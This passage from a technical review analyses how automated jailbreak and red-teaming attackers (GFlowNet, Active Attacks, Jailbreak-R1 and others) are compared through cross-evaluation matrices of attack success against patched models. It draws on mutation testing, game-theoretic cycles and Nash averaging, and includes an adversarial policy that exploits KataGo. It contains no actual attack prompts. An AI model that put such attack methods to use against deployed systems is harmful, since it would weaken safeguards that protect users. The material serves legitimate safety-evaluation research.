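The blocked shares also give the relative size of the two sets. A's patch blocks o / |B| of B's success, and B's patch blocks o / |A| of A's, so dividing the first share by the second gives |A| / |B|. In the example, 0.90 / 0.36 gives the correct ratio, 2.5. The ratio of the success rates, 6.4, does not measure relative size, and it grows without limit as the share of B's set outside A's approaches zero. By this calculation, the results behind the 440-fold ratio that Yun and colleagues report for Qwen would mean that Active Attacks found about 1.7 times as many modes as GFlowNet. For their other three target models, the figure is 1.4 to 1.5.

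### Relative and absolute coverage

These formulas do not include the size of the vulnerability set. Suppose a model has 100 failure modes, A finds 10 of them, and B finds 3 of the same 10. Then 70% of A's prompts succeed on B's patch, and none of B's succeed on A's. This is the strongest dominance possible with sets of these sizes, yet A has missed 90 modes. The table would be the same if the model had 10 modes or 1,000, but A's discovery coverage would be 100% in the first case and 1% in the second.

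Dominance is therefore evidence about relative coverage, meaning which of two attackers found more. This relative claim needs fewer assumptions than a claim about absolute coverage. B's findings need not be representative or independent of A's, because the algebra holds for any overlap above zero. Even if B had started from A's prompts and rediscovered three of A's modes, A would still have found more.

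If A's set contains all of B's, A has at least as much coverage as B however the modes are weighted, whether by count, frequency or harm. This is not guaranteed when the sets only partly overlap. In the example with 50 and 20 modes, B found two that A missed. If those two cause most of the harm, B has greater coverage by harm even though A dominates it. It is therefore more important to examine the few attacks that still get past the dominant attacker's patch than the size of the gap.

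### Where real attackers depart from the model

A patch can close more failure modes than its attacker found, at least if each unique attack counts as one. In the experiment by Kwon and colleagues, GFlowNet found about 18 unique attacks on the unpatched target and Stable-GFlowNet found 134. If GFlowNet's patch had closed only what GFlowNet found, it would have removed at most 18 of the 134, but it removed about 91. Either many of the 134 share one underlying weakness, or the patch also blocked attacks unlike any that GFlowNet had found. The safety data that went into every patch may have helped.

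A patch that generalizes widely can create dominance even when both sides find the same number of modes. Suppose A and B each find 20 modes and share 10, so the model predicts a 50% success rate in both directions. If A's patch also closes 8 of the 10 modes that only B found, B's rate drops to 10% while A's stays at 50%. A's prompts would then make better training data than B's.

Uneven sampling can even reverse the ranking. Suppose A finds 3 modes and B finds 10, including 2 of A's. A devotes 80% of its prompts to the one mode that B missed, and B devotes 95% of its prompts to the two they share. A then succeeds on B's patch 80% of the time, while B succeeds on A's patch only 5% of the time, so A dominates B even though B found more than three times as many modes.

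### GFlowNet against Jailbreak-R1

The model also assumes that every prompt works on the unpatched target. If only a share s of A's prompts work, A's success rate on B's patch becomes s × (1 − o / |A|). The raw ASR therefore depends on both how reliably A's prompts work and what share of its modes remain open. Dividing by the baseline removes s and leaves the *surviving share*, which is 1 minus the blocked share.

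The choice of measure decides the winner between two of the attackers in the table by Kwon and colleagues:

| Measure | GFlowNet on Jailbreak-R1's patch | Jailbreak-R1 on GFlowNet's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ASR | 19.86% | 2.96% |
| Unique attacks | 7.67 | 30.33 |
| Surviving share of baseline ASR | 21% | 40% |
| Surviving share of unique attacks | 43% | 40% |

GFlowNet has a much higher raw ASR, at 19.86%. But Jailbreak-R1 would have scored lower even if GFlowNet's patch had blocked nothing, because only 7.36% of its prompts succeeded on the unpatched target.

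Jailbreak-R1 finds more unique attacks than GFlowNet because its successful prompts rarely repeat the same attack. GFlowNet's 19.86% success rate amounts to about 203 successful prompts, but they fall into about 8 clusters, an average of about 26 prompts per cluster. Jailbreak-R1 has only about 30 successful prompts, but nearly all of them are different.

The count of unique attacks depends on the clustering method. On one set of prompts for the unpatched target, the main method found 15 clusters for GFlowNet and 78 for Jailbreak-R1. When Kwon and colleagues used HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of similar prompts, they found 18 for GFlowNet and 8 for Jailbreak-R1. So Jailbreak-R1 found more unique attacks only if one-off successes count as discoveries.

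The comparison is also not quite fair, because Kwon and colleagues did not retrain Jailbreak-R1 for this target. Its low baseline shows how well a ready-made attacker carried over to Qwen, and a retrained version might have found much more. Its patch was also trained on few distinct prompts. The researchers repeated its successful prompts until they had about 900 training examples, or roughly a dozen copies of each if they started from about 75. The resulting patch may be narrow, which would help GFlowNet get past it. GFlowNet's success rate on that patch also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points over three trials.

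Even the surviving share is only an approximation, because it treats the prompts that work after patching as a subset of those that worked before. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the SFT patch raised one attacker's ASR from 85% to 92%, so some prompts probably began to work only after the patch. If 10 of Jailbreak-R1's 30 successes on GFlowNet's patch were also new, only 20 of its original 75 survived, and the true surviving share would be 27% instead of 40%, not far above GFlowNet's 21%. Calculating the share correctly requires knowing which prompts worked on each model. Researchers produce this information when they fill in the table, but the published tables contain only averages.

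### Subsumption in software testing

Software testers have worked with item-by-item data of this kind for years. In *mutation testing*, they make many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with a small deliberate fault. A test "kills" a mutant if it makes the mutant behave differently from the original program, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants that a set of tests kills. For example, *Testuary* (Kammler and Sobania, 2026) uses a language model to write tests, records which mutants each test kills, and drops the tests that add nothing.

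Such records allow a stricter comparison than average success rates do. *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants* (Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues, 2016) defines this comparison for a fixed set of tests. One mutant *subsumes* another if at least one test kills it and every test that kills it also kills the other. A *dominator* is a mutant that no other mutant subsumes, except mutants killed by exactly the same tests. Tests that kill all the dominators also kill every other mutant that any test in the set can kill, so the other mutants are redundant. *Establishing Theoretical Minimal Sets of Mutants* (Ammann, Delamaro and Offutt, 2014) had earlier shown how to reduce a set of mutants to such a minimum.

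Redundant mutants can make a test look much better than it is. In a ten-mutant example from Kurtz and colleagues, one test kills seven of the nine killable mutants, for a score of 78%. But a minimal set contains only three of these mutants, and the test kills one of them, for a score of 33%.

The same analysis works on a cross-evaluation matrix if patches take the place of tests and attackers take the place of mutants. Attacker A subsumes attacker B if every patch that blocks A also blocks B. The table below applies this to the results of Kwon and colleagues. An attacker counts as blocked if a patch removes at least 90% of its baseline success. The table leaves out three attackers that hardly worked on the unpatched target, and Rainbow Teaming, whose baseline is doubtful.

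| Attacker | Patches that block it |
|---|---|
| PPO | All four |
| PPO + Curiosity | All four |
| GFlowNet | GFlowNet, Stable-GFlowNet |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Jailbreak-R1, Stable-GFlowNet |
| Stable-GFlowNet | Stable-GFlowNet |

Only Stable-GFlowNet subsumes all four of the others. Rainbow Teaming's patch blocks two of the five attackers, but every patch blocks those two, which are both PPO attackers, so its 40% success rate is uninformative. Neither GFlowNet nor Jailbreak-R1 subsumes the other, because each one's patch blocks its own attacks but not enough of the other's. They are better described as incomparable than ranked, since their order changes with the measure.

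These relations hold only for the patches in the table. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) likewise treats a set of mutants as minimal only with respect to a given set of tests. Without Stable-GFlowNet's patch, no patch in the table would block Stable-GFlowNet, and the dominators would be GFlowNet and Jailbreak-R1. The number of tests limits how many mutants can be mutually incomparable. By the paper's formula, a matrix with four patches can contain at most six mutually incomparable attackers, and one with six patches at most twenty, if attackers blocked by the same patches are counted as one.

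Kurtz and colleagues explain that a mutant that survives every test may contain a fault the tests miss, or it may be equivalent to the original program, in which case no test could kill it. Similarly, a prompt that gets past every patch may exploit a weakness that all the patches missed, or it may be a harmless question that the model should answer.

A patch that refuses everything would make its attacker appear to dominate all the others. Mutation testing has a similar problem, because a test that only checks whether the program's source code has changed would kill every mutant without testing what the program does. Kammler and Sobania remove such tests before they calculate a score.

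Mutation testing has not solved the problem of absolute coverage. *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (2026) notes that true subsumption, which does not depend on the tests at hand, is undecidable, so no general procedure can determine it. Researchers therefore rely on the tests they have. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) compares three ways of generating mutants. It pools the mutants from all three, removes the redundant ones, and measures how many of the rest each method's tests kill. The scores are 82%, 77% and 66%. These scores are also relative, because a fault that none of the three methods produced is missing from the pool and doesn't lower any of them.

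Subsumption between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1993) showed that one test criterion, a rule about what a set of tests must cover, can subsume another without being better at detecting faults. Many different sets of tests can satisfy the same criterion, and an attack method similarly produces different prompts each time someone trains it. A's prompts may therefore cover everything B's do in one run but not in the next.

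### Asymmetries that hold on every measure

Kwon and colleagues built patches for four attackers, which form six pairs. Only GFlowNet and Jailbreak-R1 rank differently against each other depending on whether the measure is raw ASR, unique attacks or surviving share. In each row below, the attacker named first is ahead on all three measures, and its figure on the other's patch is listed first.

| Pair | Raw ASR | Unique attacks | Surviving share of baseline ASR |
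|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-GFlowNet, GFlowNet | 22.53% vs. 0.03% | 43 vs. 0.3 | 24% vs. 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet, Jailbreak-R1 | 56.25% vs. 0.55% | 88 vs. 6 | 61% vs. 7% |
| Stable-GFlowNet, Rainbow Teaming | 83.24% vs. 0.23% | 110 vs. 2 | 90% vs. 6% |
| GFlowNet, Rainbow Teaming | 64.13% vs. 0.33% | 14 vs. 3 | 68% vs. 9% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Rainbow Teaming | 4.82% vs. 0.46% | 6 vs. 5 | 65% vs. 12% |

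The surviving shares for Rainbow Teaming use the lower of its two conflicting baselines, 38 successes in 1,024 prompts. The higher baseline would widen the gaps. In the last row, the figure of 6 unique attacks for Jailbreak-R1 is probably a misprint. The same figure, with the same standard deviation, appears for Jailbreak-R1 on Stable-GFlowNet's patch. An ASR of 4.82% also means about 49 successes, and most of them should be unique because Jailbreak-R1 rarely repeats itself.

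Stable-GFlowNet's lead over GFlowNet is the most convincing of the five. The researchers trained both attackers against the same target, and both succeeded with more than 90% of their prompts before patching, so differences in reliability explain little of the lead. Stable-GFlowNet also has more clusters under all three clustering methods, including 81 clusters against GFlowNet's 18 with HDBSCAN. Its lead over Jailbreak-R1 is less certain because Jailbreak-R1 was not trained for this target.

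The results differ when we count harm categories. Stable-GFlowNet and Jailbreak-R1 each cover seven, Rainbow Teaming covers five, and GFlowNet covers four. GFlowNet may have searched a few categories more thoroughly, but we can't confirm this from the matrix because its cells don't separate attacks by category.

Yun and colleagues do not report unique attacks for each cell, so readers can check their results on only two of the three measures. Active Attacks beats GFlowNet on both measures for all four target models. It keeps between 28% and 40% of its baseline success after GFlowNet's patch, while GFlowNet keeps less than 1% after Active Attacks' patch. Active Attacks also beats REINFORCE and PPO + Novelty on both measures for every target, though it had the advantage of training against patched models.

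Whether PPO + Novelty or GFlowNet does better depends on the target model. On Qwen, 32% of PPO + Novelty's prompts succeeded against GFlowNet's patch, and 20% of GFlowNet's prompts succeeded against PPO + Novelty's, although results varied enormously across the three runs. GFlowNet was ahead on the other targets, by 50% to 0.3% on Llama, 57% to 33% on Gemma and 30% to 0% on Mistral.

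## Intransitivity: when attackers cannot be put in order

Asymmetric dominance is a relation between two attackers. Naming the best of several also requires the pairwise results to be consistent. If A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. If C beats A instead, the results are *intransitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no ranking agrees with all of them.

### The head-to-head margin

The *head-to-head margin* of attacker i over attacker j is i's success rate on j's patch minus j's success rate on i's patch:

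margin of i over j = a(i|j) − a(j|i)

Attacker i beats attacker j if the margin of i over j is positive. The margin of j over i is the same number with the opposite sign. A *cycle* is a chain of attackers in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

A cycle among the lower-ranked attackers matters little, because an attacker that beats all the others is still the best. When the cycle is at the top, every attacker loses to at least one other, so pairwise wins do not define a "method with the best coverage".

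Averaging each attacker's margins still gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on which other attackers are in the table. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same amount, so their averages are equal. Adding a copy of B then ranks A first, because A now has two wins. Some scoring methods from game-playing AI still work when there are cycles and copies.

For a fixed vulnerability set and fixed failure-mode weights, each attacker's coverage is a single number, so coverage can't be cyclic. If the margins form a cycle, at least one of them must favor an attacker that didn't cover more. Margins can also be wrong when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, an attacker with three modes dominated one with ten, and no cycle was possible because there were only two attackers.

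### A cycle from three failure modes

Suppose a model has three failure modes, and three attackers divide their prompts among them as follows:

| Attacker | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Every prompt works on the unpatched model, and each patch closes the two modes its attacker used. B's patch leaves mode 1 open, so 90% of A's prompts succeed against it. A's patch leaves mode 3 open, so 10% of B's prompts succeed against it. A therefore beats B, and for the same reason B beats C and C beats A, each by 90% to 10%.

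Yet each attacker found two of the three modes, so all three have the same coverage if the modes have equal weight. A developer who saw only that A beat B might discard B's prompts, even though a patch built from both attackers' prompts would close all three modes.

This example drops the assumption that each attacker spreads its prompts evenly over the modes it found. Under even sampling, the attacker that found more modes wins whenever two attackers' sets of modes overlap. A cycle would then be impossible, because A would need to have found more modes than B, B more than C, and C more than A. If the attackers in the example had split their prompts equally between their two modes, every off-diagonal success rate would be 50% and every margin would be zero.

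Real attackers also concentrate on certain topics. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an attacker trained against a fixed model devoted 54.7% of its prompts to stealing and another 23.1% to killing.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured how closely new attacks follow old ones. Early in a run that trained an attacker and a defender together, 13.4% of new attacks had a previous success as their nearest neighbor, compared with 9.3% expected from the share of earlier attacks that had succeeded. Attacks near a previous success also worked about 13 percentage points more often than the others. This advantage was about the same just after a defender update as between updates, so updating the defender did little to remove the incentive to stay close to old successes.

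### Two other routes to a cycle

A cycle can occur even when attackers sample evenly, if patches close modes that their attackers didn't find. Suppose A, B and C each find one mode, and the three modes are different. A's patch also closes B's mode, B's patch also closes C's, and C's patch also closes A's. Every prompt from A then succeeds against B's patch, while none of B's prompts succeed against A's patch, so A beats B. In the same way, B beats C and C beats A.

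Patches seem to protect against some attackers better than others. On Qwen, REINFORCE's patch stopped most of GFlowNet's attacks, while GFlowNet's patch cut PPO + Novelty's success by only about half. How widely a patch protects may depend as much on the wording of its prompts as on how many weaknesses those prompts exploit.

The remaining way a cycle can arise is through patches that open new weaknesses. Even attackers that find the same vulnerabilities can form a cycle if B's patch makes the model more vulnerable to A, C's patch makes it more vulnerable to B, and A's patch makes it more vulnerable to C.

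A related problem occurs when a defender trains in several rounds. *DACE* (2026) calls it "adversarial forgetting" and measures it as the average change in the success rate of earlier attacks:

forgetting = average of (success rate now − success rate at the earlier time)

If this exceeds a chosen tolerance, the defender has become more vulnerable to attacks it once resisted. *DACE* counters this by replaying old attacks during training. *FORK* keeps every saved version of its attacker and guardrail because training only against the latest opponent can reopen old weaknesses.

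In a cross-evaluation matrix, each patch starts from a fresh copy of the target, so it cannot undo an earlier patch. It can still weaken the caution the target already had, but this effect was much smaller in the experiment by Yun and colleagues than in the image-classifier grids.

### Splitting the margins into two parts

A table can have a cyclic part even when no attackers in it form a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how to separate the part of a table that a ranking explains from the cyclic part. The method works for any table in which the entry for j against i is the negative of the entry for i against j, as is always true of margins.

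Each attacker's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of attackers. The *transitive part* of each margin is the difference between the two attackers' scores, and the *cyclic part* is the remainder. With three attackers A, B and C, the cyclic part is the same size for every pair, and it favors A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse.

On Qwen, the margins among PPO + Novelty, GFlowNet and REINFORCE come from six cells of the table by Yun and colleagues. For example, PPO + Novelty beats GFlowNet 32.10% to 20.05%, a margin of 12.05 points. The scores are 7.24 for PPO + Novelty, −0.08 for GFlowNet and −7.16 for REINFORCE.

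| Pair | Margin (points) | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO + Novelty over GFlowNet | 12.05 | 7.32 | 4.73 |
| GFlowNet over REINFORCE | 11.81 | 7.08 | 4.73 |
| REINFORCE over PPO + Novelty | −9.67 | −14.40 | 4.73 |

If scores alone explained the table, PPO + Novelty's lead over REINFORCE would be the sum of its lead over GFlowNet and GFlowNet's lead over REINFORCE, which is 23.86 points. Its actual lead is 9.67. Dividing the 14.19-point difference equally among the three pairs gives the cyclic part of 4.73.

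The squares of the transitive and cyclic parts add up to the squares of the margins, so each part can be given as a share of the total. In the Qwen triad, 18% of the variation is cyclic and 82% is transitive. In the three-mode example, all three scores are zero, so the table is 100% cyclic.

The 18% does not indicate a problem, because the margins have a cyclic part even when every attacker samples evenly, unless the overlaps between the sets balance. Three attackers form an actual cycle only if the cyclic part is larger than the transitive part for every pair where the two have opposite signs. For a cycle to form on Qwen, REINFORCE would have to gain almost 10 points on PPO + Novelty.

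Balduzzi and colleagues mainly apply the split to games, using the logarithm of each player's odds of winning. They prove that a single rating per player can reproduce all the win probabilities only if the log odds around every triangle of players add up to zero. Elo, the system used in chess, is one such rating system. It predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so it can't represent a cycle.

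### A different order on each target

The mean defense rates that Yun and colleagues report give no cycle among the four attackers that learn from feedback, on any of the four target models. Active Attacks beats the other three every time, by at least 20 points. Below first place, however, the order changes:

| Margin (points) | Qwen | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet over PPO + Novelty | −12.05 | 49.25 | 23.67 | 30.05 |
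| GFlowNet over REINFORCE | 11.81 | 12.95 | 58.07 | 39.32 |
| PPO + Novelty over REINFORCE | 9.67 | −2.90 | 7.61 | 0.00 |
| Second place | PPO + Novelty | GFlowNet | GFlowNet | GFlowNet |
| Third place | GFlowNet | REINFORCE | PPO + Novelty | Tie |
| Fourth place | REINFORCE | PPO + Novelty | REINFORCE | Tie |
| Cyclic share of these three | 18% | 14% | 6% | 1% |

PPO + Novelty leads the three on Qwen and comes last on Llama. About 93% of its prompts for Llama worked on the unpatched model, but every other attacker's patch stopped at least 97% of them, even the patches from ICL and SFT, whose own prompts rarely worked. PPO + Novelty apparently found attacks that were effective but easy to block. Dividing each success rate by its baseline doesn't change the order on any target.

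The Qwen result is weakly supported, because the published mean and standard deviation imply that about 96% of PPO + Novelty's prompts got past GFlowNet's patch in one of three runs and almost none did in the other two. GFlowNet's second place on the other three targets is better supported, at least against PPO + Novelty on Llama and Mistral, where the margins are large and PPO + Novelty's success rates against GFlowNet's patch hardly varied between runs.

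A change in the order of attackers between targets is different from a cycle. Each target has its own vulnerabilities, so one method may really find more on Qwen and another more on Llama. But such a change limits what a paper can conclude from a single target. A matrix compares the attackers that the methods produced against one model, which isn't enough to support a general claim about the methods, such as "GFlowNet searches more thoroughly than PPO + Novelty."

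The earlier table by Lee and colleagues and the later one by Kwon and colleagues also contain no cycles. The Kwon table has none on any of the three measures (raw ASR, unique attacks and surviving share), although the order of GFlowNet and Jailbreak-R1 depends on the measure.

This is reassuring but weak evidence. An attacker that beats all its rivals can't be part of a cycle, so only the other three attackers in Yun and colleagues' results could form one. If coin flips had decided the results among those three, there would still have been a 42% chance of no cycle on any of the three targets without a tie. Papers also tend to introduce a method by showing that it beats every rival, so tables with a cycle at the top may be less likely to be published.

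### Cycles in games

Games provide clearer examples, because players can meet many times and the result of each game is usually clear. Balduzzi and colleagues examined three Go programs: two variants of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The variant with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat the variant with a policy network, which proposes moves, in 70% of their games. The policy variant won every game against Zen, and Zen beat the value variant in 60% of their games. Elo ratings fitted to a larger group of programs predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings.

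Applying the same split to these programs' differences in win rate gives a cyclic share of about 71%, compared with 18% for Qwen. So a table of strong players can be mostly cyclic, at least for a chosen trio.

A more extreme example comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

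Wang and colleagues' adversary can beat the Go program KataGo, and KataGo can beat human professionals, but most amateurs can beat the adversary. The adversary wins by luring KataGo into one particular mistake, which human players don't make. Wang and colleagues treat this intransitivity as a useful sign, because an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs must be exploiting a specific weakness. They would hesitate to call a new program an attack if it beat KataGo simply by playing better Go.

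The comparison with red-teaming is limited because the Go adversary trained directly against KataGo, while a fixed attacker in a matrix hasn't trained against its rivals' patches and can't specialize in beating them. A matrix with retrained attackers would be closer to the Go experiment and might contain more cycles, because each attacker could adapt to the quirks of each patched model.

The result also conflicts with the popular *spinning top* hypothesis about games, which holds that cycles are common among players of middling skill and rare among the very weak and the very strong. If attackers followed this pattern, cycles would become less of a problem as methods improved. KataGo, however, is very strong and still belongs to a cycle, although its opponents in that cycle are much weaker overall.

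Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, tested the hypothesis on games from a collection of more than a billion played online between people. They grouped players by rating, built a table of average results between groups, and counted the three-way cycles through each group. The count peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and fell toward both ends. The pattern was similar in every year they examined and on two chess sites.

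These cycles are between rating groups, so they don't show that any three individual players beat one another in a circle. Sanjaya and colleagues counted any positive average as a win, however small, so some cycles may be noise. They also filled empty cells with Elo predictions, which can't form a cycle by themselves. Most players have ratings near the middle, so empty cells are probably more common at the extremes, and filling them could account for part of the narrowing at both ends.

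### Language models

Published counts of cycles among language-model attackers and defenders are hard to find. The closest recent case is *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4.1 mini wrote and revised programs for Core War, a game where two or more programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Each program both attacks and defends, like a red-teaming method that supplies both attack prompts and a patch.

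In each round, the model evolved a new program to beat earlier winners. Kumar and colleagues then counted cycles, which are trios where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Training each new program against up to ten previous winners, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of cycles by 77%. Training against a single opponent also produced narrow specialists. In a separate experiment, the model evolved one program against each of 294 human-written opponents. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96% of these opponents, but the average program beat or tied only 28%.

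Language models also produce cycles when they play ordinary games. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) held tournaments in five board games and found cycles in the results. Each pairing was a best-of-three match, so luck may explain some of the cycles.

In red-teaming, the main claim of strong intransitivity comes from Ma and colleagues. They trained growing populations of attackers and defenders and found that the variance of the results rose and then fell, which they interpreted as the shape of a spinning top. But variance doesn't distinguish cycles from large differences in skill. A population with a few excellent attackers and many poor ones would have high variance and could still have a perfect ranking.

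Other training runs look more orderly. *GPT-Red* reports that later versions of its attacker almost always did better against every saved version of the defender. In *CHASE*, the defender's average harm score on five attacks it had not trained on fell from 0.272 after one round to 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three. *CHASE* presents the shrinking gains as a sign that the contest is converging. However, a defender's score on a fixed set of attacks can improve steadily even if the attackers it trains against keep returning to earlier strategies.

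Successive versions of one attacker should also be easier to rank than rival methods, since each version builds on the last. *GPT-Red* also contains evidence against a single ranking. When only the attacker trained, it improved mainly against the defender it was training on and did worse against others. Most attackers in the published matrices train this way, against a fixed target. In another experiment, an early version of the attacker faced nine fixed defenders, and the attacks it found against one often failed against another.

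The threat from intransitivity therefore depends on how readers use the published tables. Within one table, a method that beats every rival by 20 points or more is unlikely to lose first place to a hidden cycle. For these comparisons, the threat is mostly theoretical so far. Uneven sampling is a more immediate concern because it can make a single margin misleading even without a cycle.

Intransitivity matters more in practice when readers combine tables from different papers. Active Attacks and Stable-GFlowNet both beat GFlowNet on the same Qwen model, but even if the experiments had been identical, these results wouldn't show which of the two would win a direct comparison. A future method that beats Active Attacks might still lose to GFlowNet, so its developers would need to test it against older methods too.

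## What game-playing AI learned from the same kind of table

Researchers who build game-playing programs also run each one against a *population* of others, including many older ones, because a program that beats last year's champion may still lose to an opponent the champion could beat. They record the average results in a *payoff table*. They can then study the table as a small game in which each player makes one move by choosing a program from the list.

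A cross-evaluation matrix can be treated as a game of this kind in two ways. In the first, a defender chooses a patch, an opponent chooses an attacker, and the defense rate in that cell is the defender's payoff. In the second, each attacker and its patch are a single player, and the head-to-head margin is the result of a match. The same data can produce a tie for first place in one game and a clear winner in the other.

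### Agents that only play well with their partners

Two agents that learn together may become good only at playing each other. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect with a table of *joint policy correlation*. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in a grid world and repeated the training with different seeds. They then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run. The diagonal cells contain the scores of agents that trained together. If D is the average of the diagonal cells and O the average of the others, the proportional loss from changing partners is:

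loss = (D − O) / D

In laser tag, agents score points by hitting each other with a beam. On one map the diagonal average was 30.44 and the off-diagonal average was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two other maps the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. The loss was under 3% in two games that required no coordination. Training agents against mixtures of earlier opponents instead of a single partner reduced the three laser-tag losses to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%.

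The same formula applies to the Qwen table by Yun and colleagues. The six patches stop an average of 99.6% of prompts on the diagonal and 75.3% elsewhere, a loss of 24%. The loss ranges from about 60% for the ICL patch to zero for the Active Attacks patch.

Losses in a cross-evaluation matrix are harder to interpret than those in laser tag. The laser-tag runs differed only in their seeds, so the gap must come from agents adapting to their partners. The attackers in a cross-evaluation matrix use different methods, so a gap may also mean that one found weaknesses the other missed, which is what the matrix is meant to detect.

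A closer equivalent would be to test a patch built from one run of an attacker on prompts from another run of the same attacker. Yun and colleagues trained each attacker three times, so this comparison would require only more testing. If a patch built from one GFlowNet run failed to stop prompts from another GFlowNet run, its failure to stop prompts from Active Attacks would be weaker evidence that Active Attacks searches better.

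### Scoring against an equilibrium

A row average gives every opponent the same weight, so it depends on which opponents are in the table. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues illustrate this with three agents and three tasks, on which agent A averages 86 points, B 85 and C 84. Adding a near-copy of the third task, C's best, reverses the order, with C at 88, B at 85 and A at 84. The Qwen table also has two near-copies among its columns, since the defense rates against ICL and SFT are almost identical.

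Their alternative, *Nash averaging*, gets the weights from the game itself. In the version with patches and attackers, the defender picks a patch, or a random mix of patches, to make the defense rate as high as possible. The opponent picks a mix of attackers to make it as low as possible. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of mixes from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If q(j) is the equilibrium weight on attacker j and S(i, j) is the defense rate of patch i against that attacker, then:

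score of patch i = sum over all attackers j of q(j) × S(i, j)

When a game has many equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly (the one with the highest entropy).

Copies do not affect the scores, because they share the weight a single entry would get. In rock-paper-scissors with scissors entered twice, rock and paper still get a third each and the two copies of scissors get a sixth each. Weak opponents usually get no weight, since nobody trying to lower the defense rate would choose them. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators can include every agent and task they have.

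"Re-evaluating Evaluation" applied the method to published scores for 20 agents playing 54 Atari games. With this method, human players tied for first place with the best programs, although several programs had higher average scores. The paper concludes that the collection contained too many games that programs were already good at.

### The Qwen table rescored

The Active Attacks patch has the highest row average on Qwen, at 99.31%, followed by the patches from GFlowNet (89.27%), PPO + Novelty (88.53%) and REINFORCE (87.66%). Nash averaging ranks them in a different order.

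The Active Attacks patch does worst against PPO + Novelty, stopping 97.10% of its prompts. An opponent who expected this patch would therefore choose PPO + Novelty. But a defender who expected PPO + Novelty would switch to the patch built from its prompts, which stops 100% of them. That patch stops only about 77% of prompts from Active Attacks, so the opponent would switch too. Neither player can settle on one choice, and the equilibrium depends on four cells:

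| Patch | Against PPO + Novelty | Against Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Active Attacks | 97.10% | 99.19% |
| PPO + Novelty | 100.00% | 76.79% |

The opponent's best mix makes the two patches equally good. If q is the weight on PPO + Novelty, then:

97.10q + 99.19(1 − q) = 100q + 76.79(1 − q)

This gives q = 22.40 / 25.30, or 88.5%, and leaves 11.5% for Active Attacks. The other four attackers get no weight because the defender's equilibrium mix stops more of their prompts. Both patches score 97.34%, compared with 67.99% for GFlowNet's patch and 67.25% for REINFORCE's.

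PPO + Novelty's patch has moved from third place to a tie for first, although it lets through almost a quarter of the prompts from Active Attacks. Its score comes almost entirely from the diagonal cell where it faces the attacker it trained on. Every column of a cross-evaluation matrix has such a cell, and an equilibrium can put most of its weight there. The Atari data has no equivalent, because no game has a special connection to one program.

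The tie also depends on the 97.10% figure, which varied between runs by more than the 2.09 points separating it from 99.19%. If the Active Attacks patch had stopped 99.18% of PPO + Novelty's prompts, the PPO + Novelty column would have had 96% of the weight, and the two patches would still have tied. At 99.20%, the column would have had no weight, and the PPO + Novelty patch's score would have dropped to 76.79%. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump like this. They prove only that a small error in the table leaves the equilibrium mix nearly unbeatable, so the weights or an individual score can still change a lot.

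The weights also change from one target model to the next:

| Target model | Attackers with weight | Active Attacks patch | GFlowNet patch | PPO + Novelty patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | PPO + Novelty (88.5%), Active Attacks (11.5%) | 97.34% | 67.99% | 97.34% |
| Llama | All six equally | 100.00% | 90.77% | 80.89% |
| Gemma | GFlowNet only | 99.35% | 98.83% | 43.00% |
| Mistral | Active Attacks only | 99.06% | 68.68% | 27.83% |

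On Llama, the Active Attacks patch stopped every attack, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one attacker over another. The highest-entropy rule then weights every column equally, including the two for attackers that hardly ever work, so the result is the ordinary row average. On Gemma, all the weight falls on GFlowNet's own column, so GFlowNet's patch almost ties for first even though it lets through 26% of the prompts from Active Attacks.

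Head-to-head margins avoid the diagonal problem because an attacker's margin against itself is always zero. Active Attacks beats every rival on all four targets, so in this version of the game it gets all the weight and ranks first with no ties. Every other attacker's score is its margin against Active Attacks. On Qwen, those scores are −20.3 points for PPO + Novelty, −26.5 for REINFORCE and −31.2 for GFlowNet. GFlowNet ranks below REINFORCE even though it beats REINFORCE by 11.8 points head to head.

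Anyone who applies Nash averaging to a cross-evaluation matrix should publish the weights with the scores. If most of the weight is on one column, readers can then check whether that column is noisy and whether a high score depends on a diagonal cell. Leaving the diagonal out of a row average is a simpler precaution, though each patch is then scored against a slightly different set of attackers.

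### Votes instead of scores

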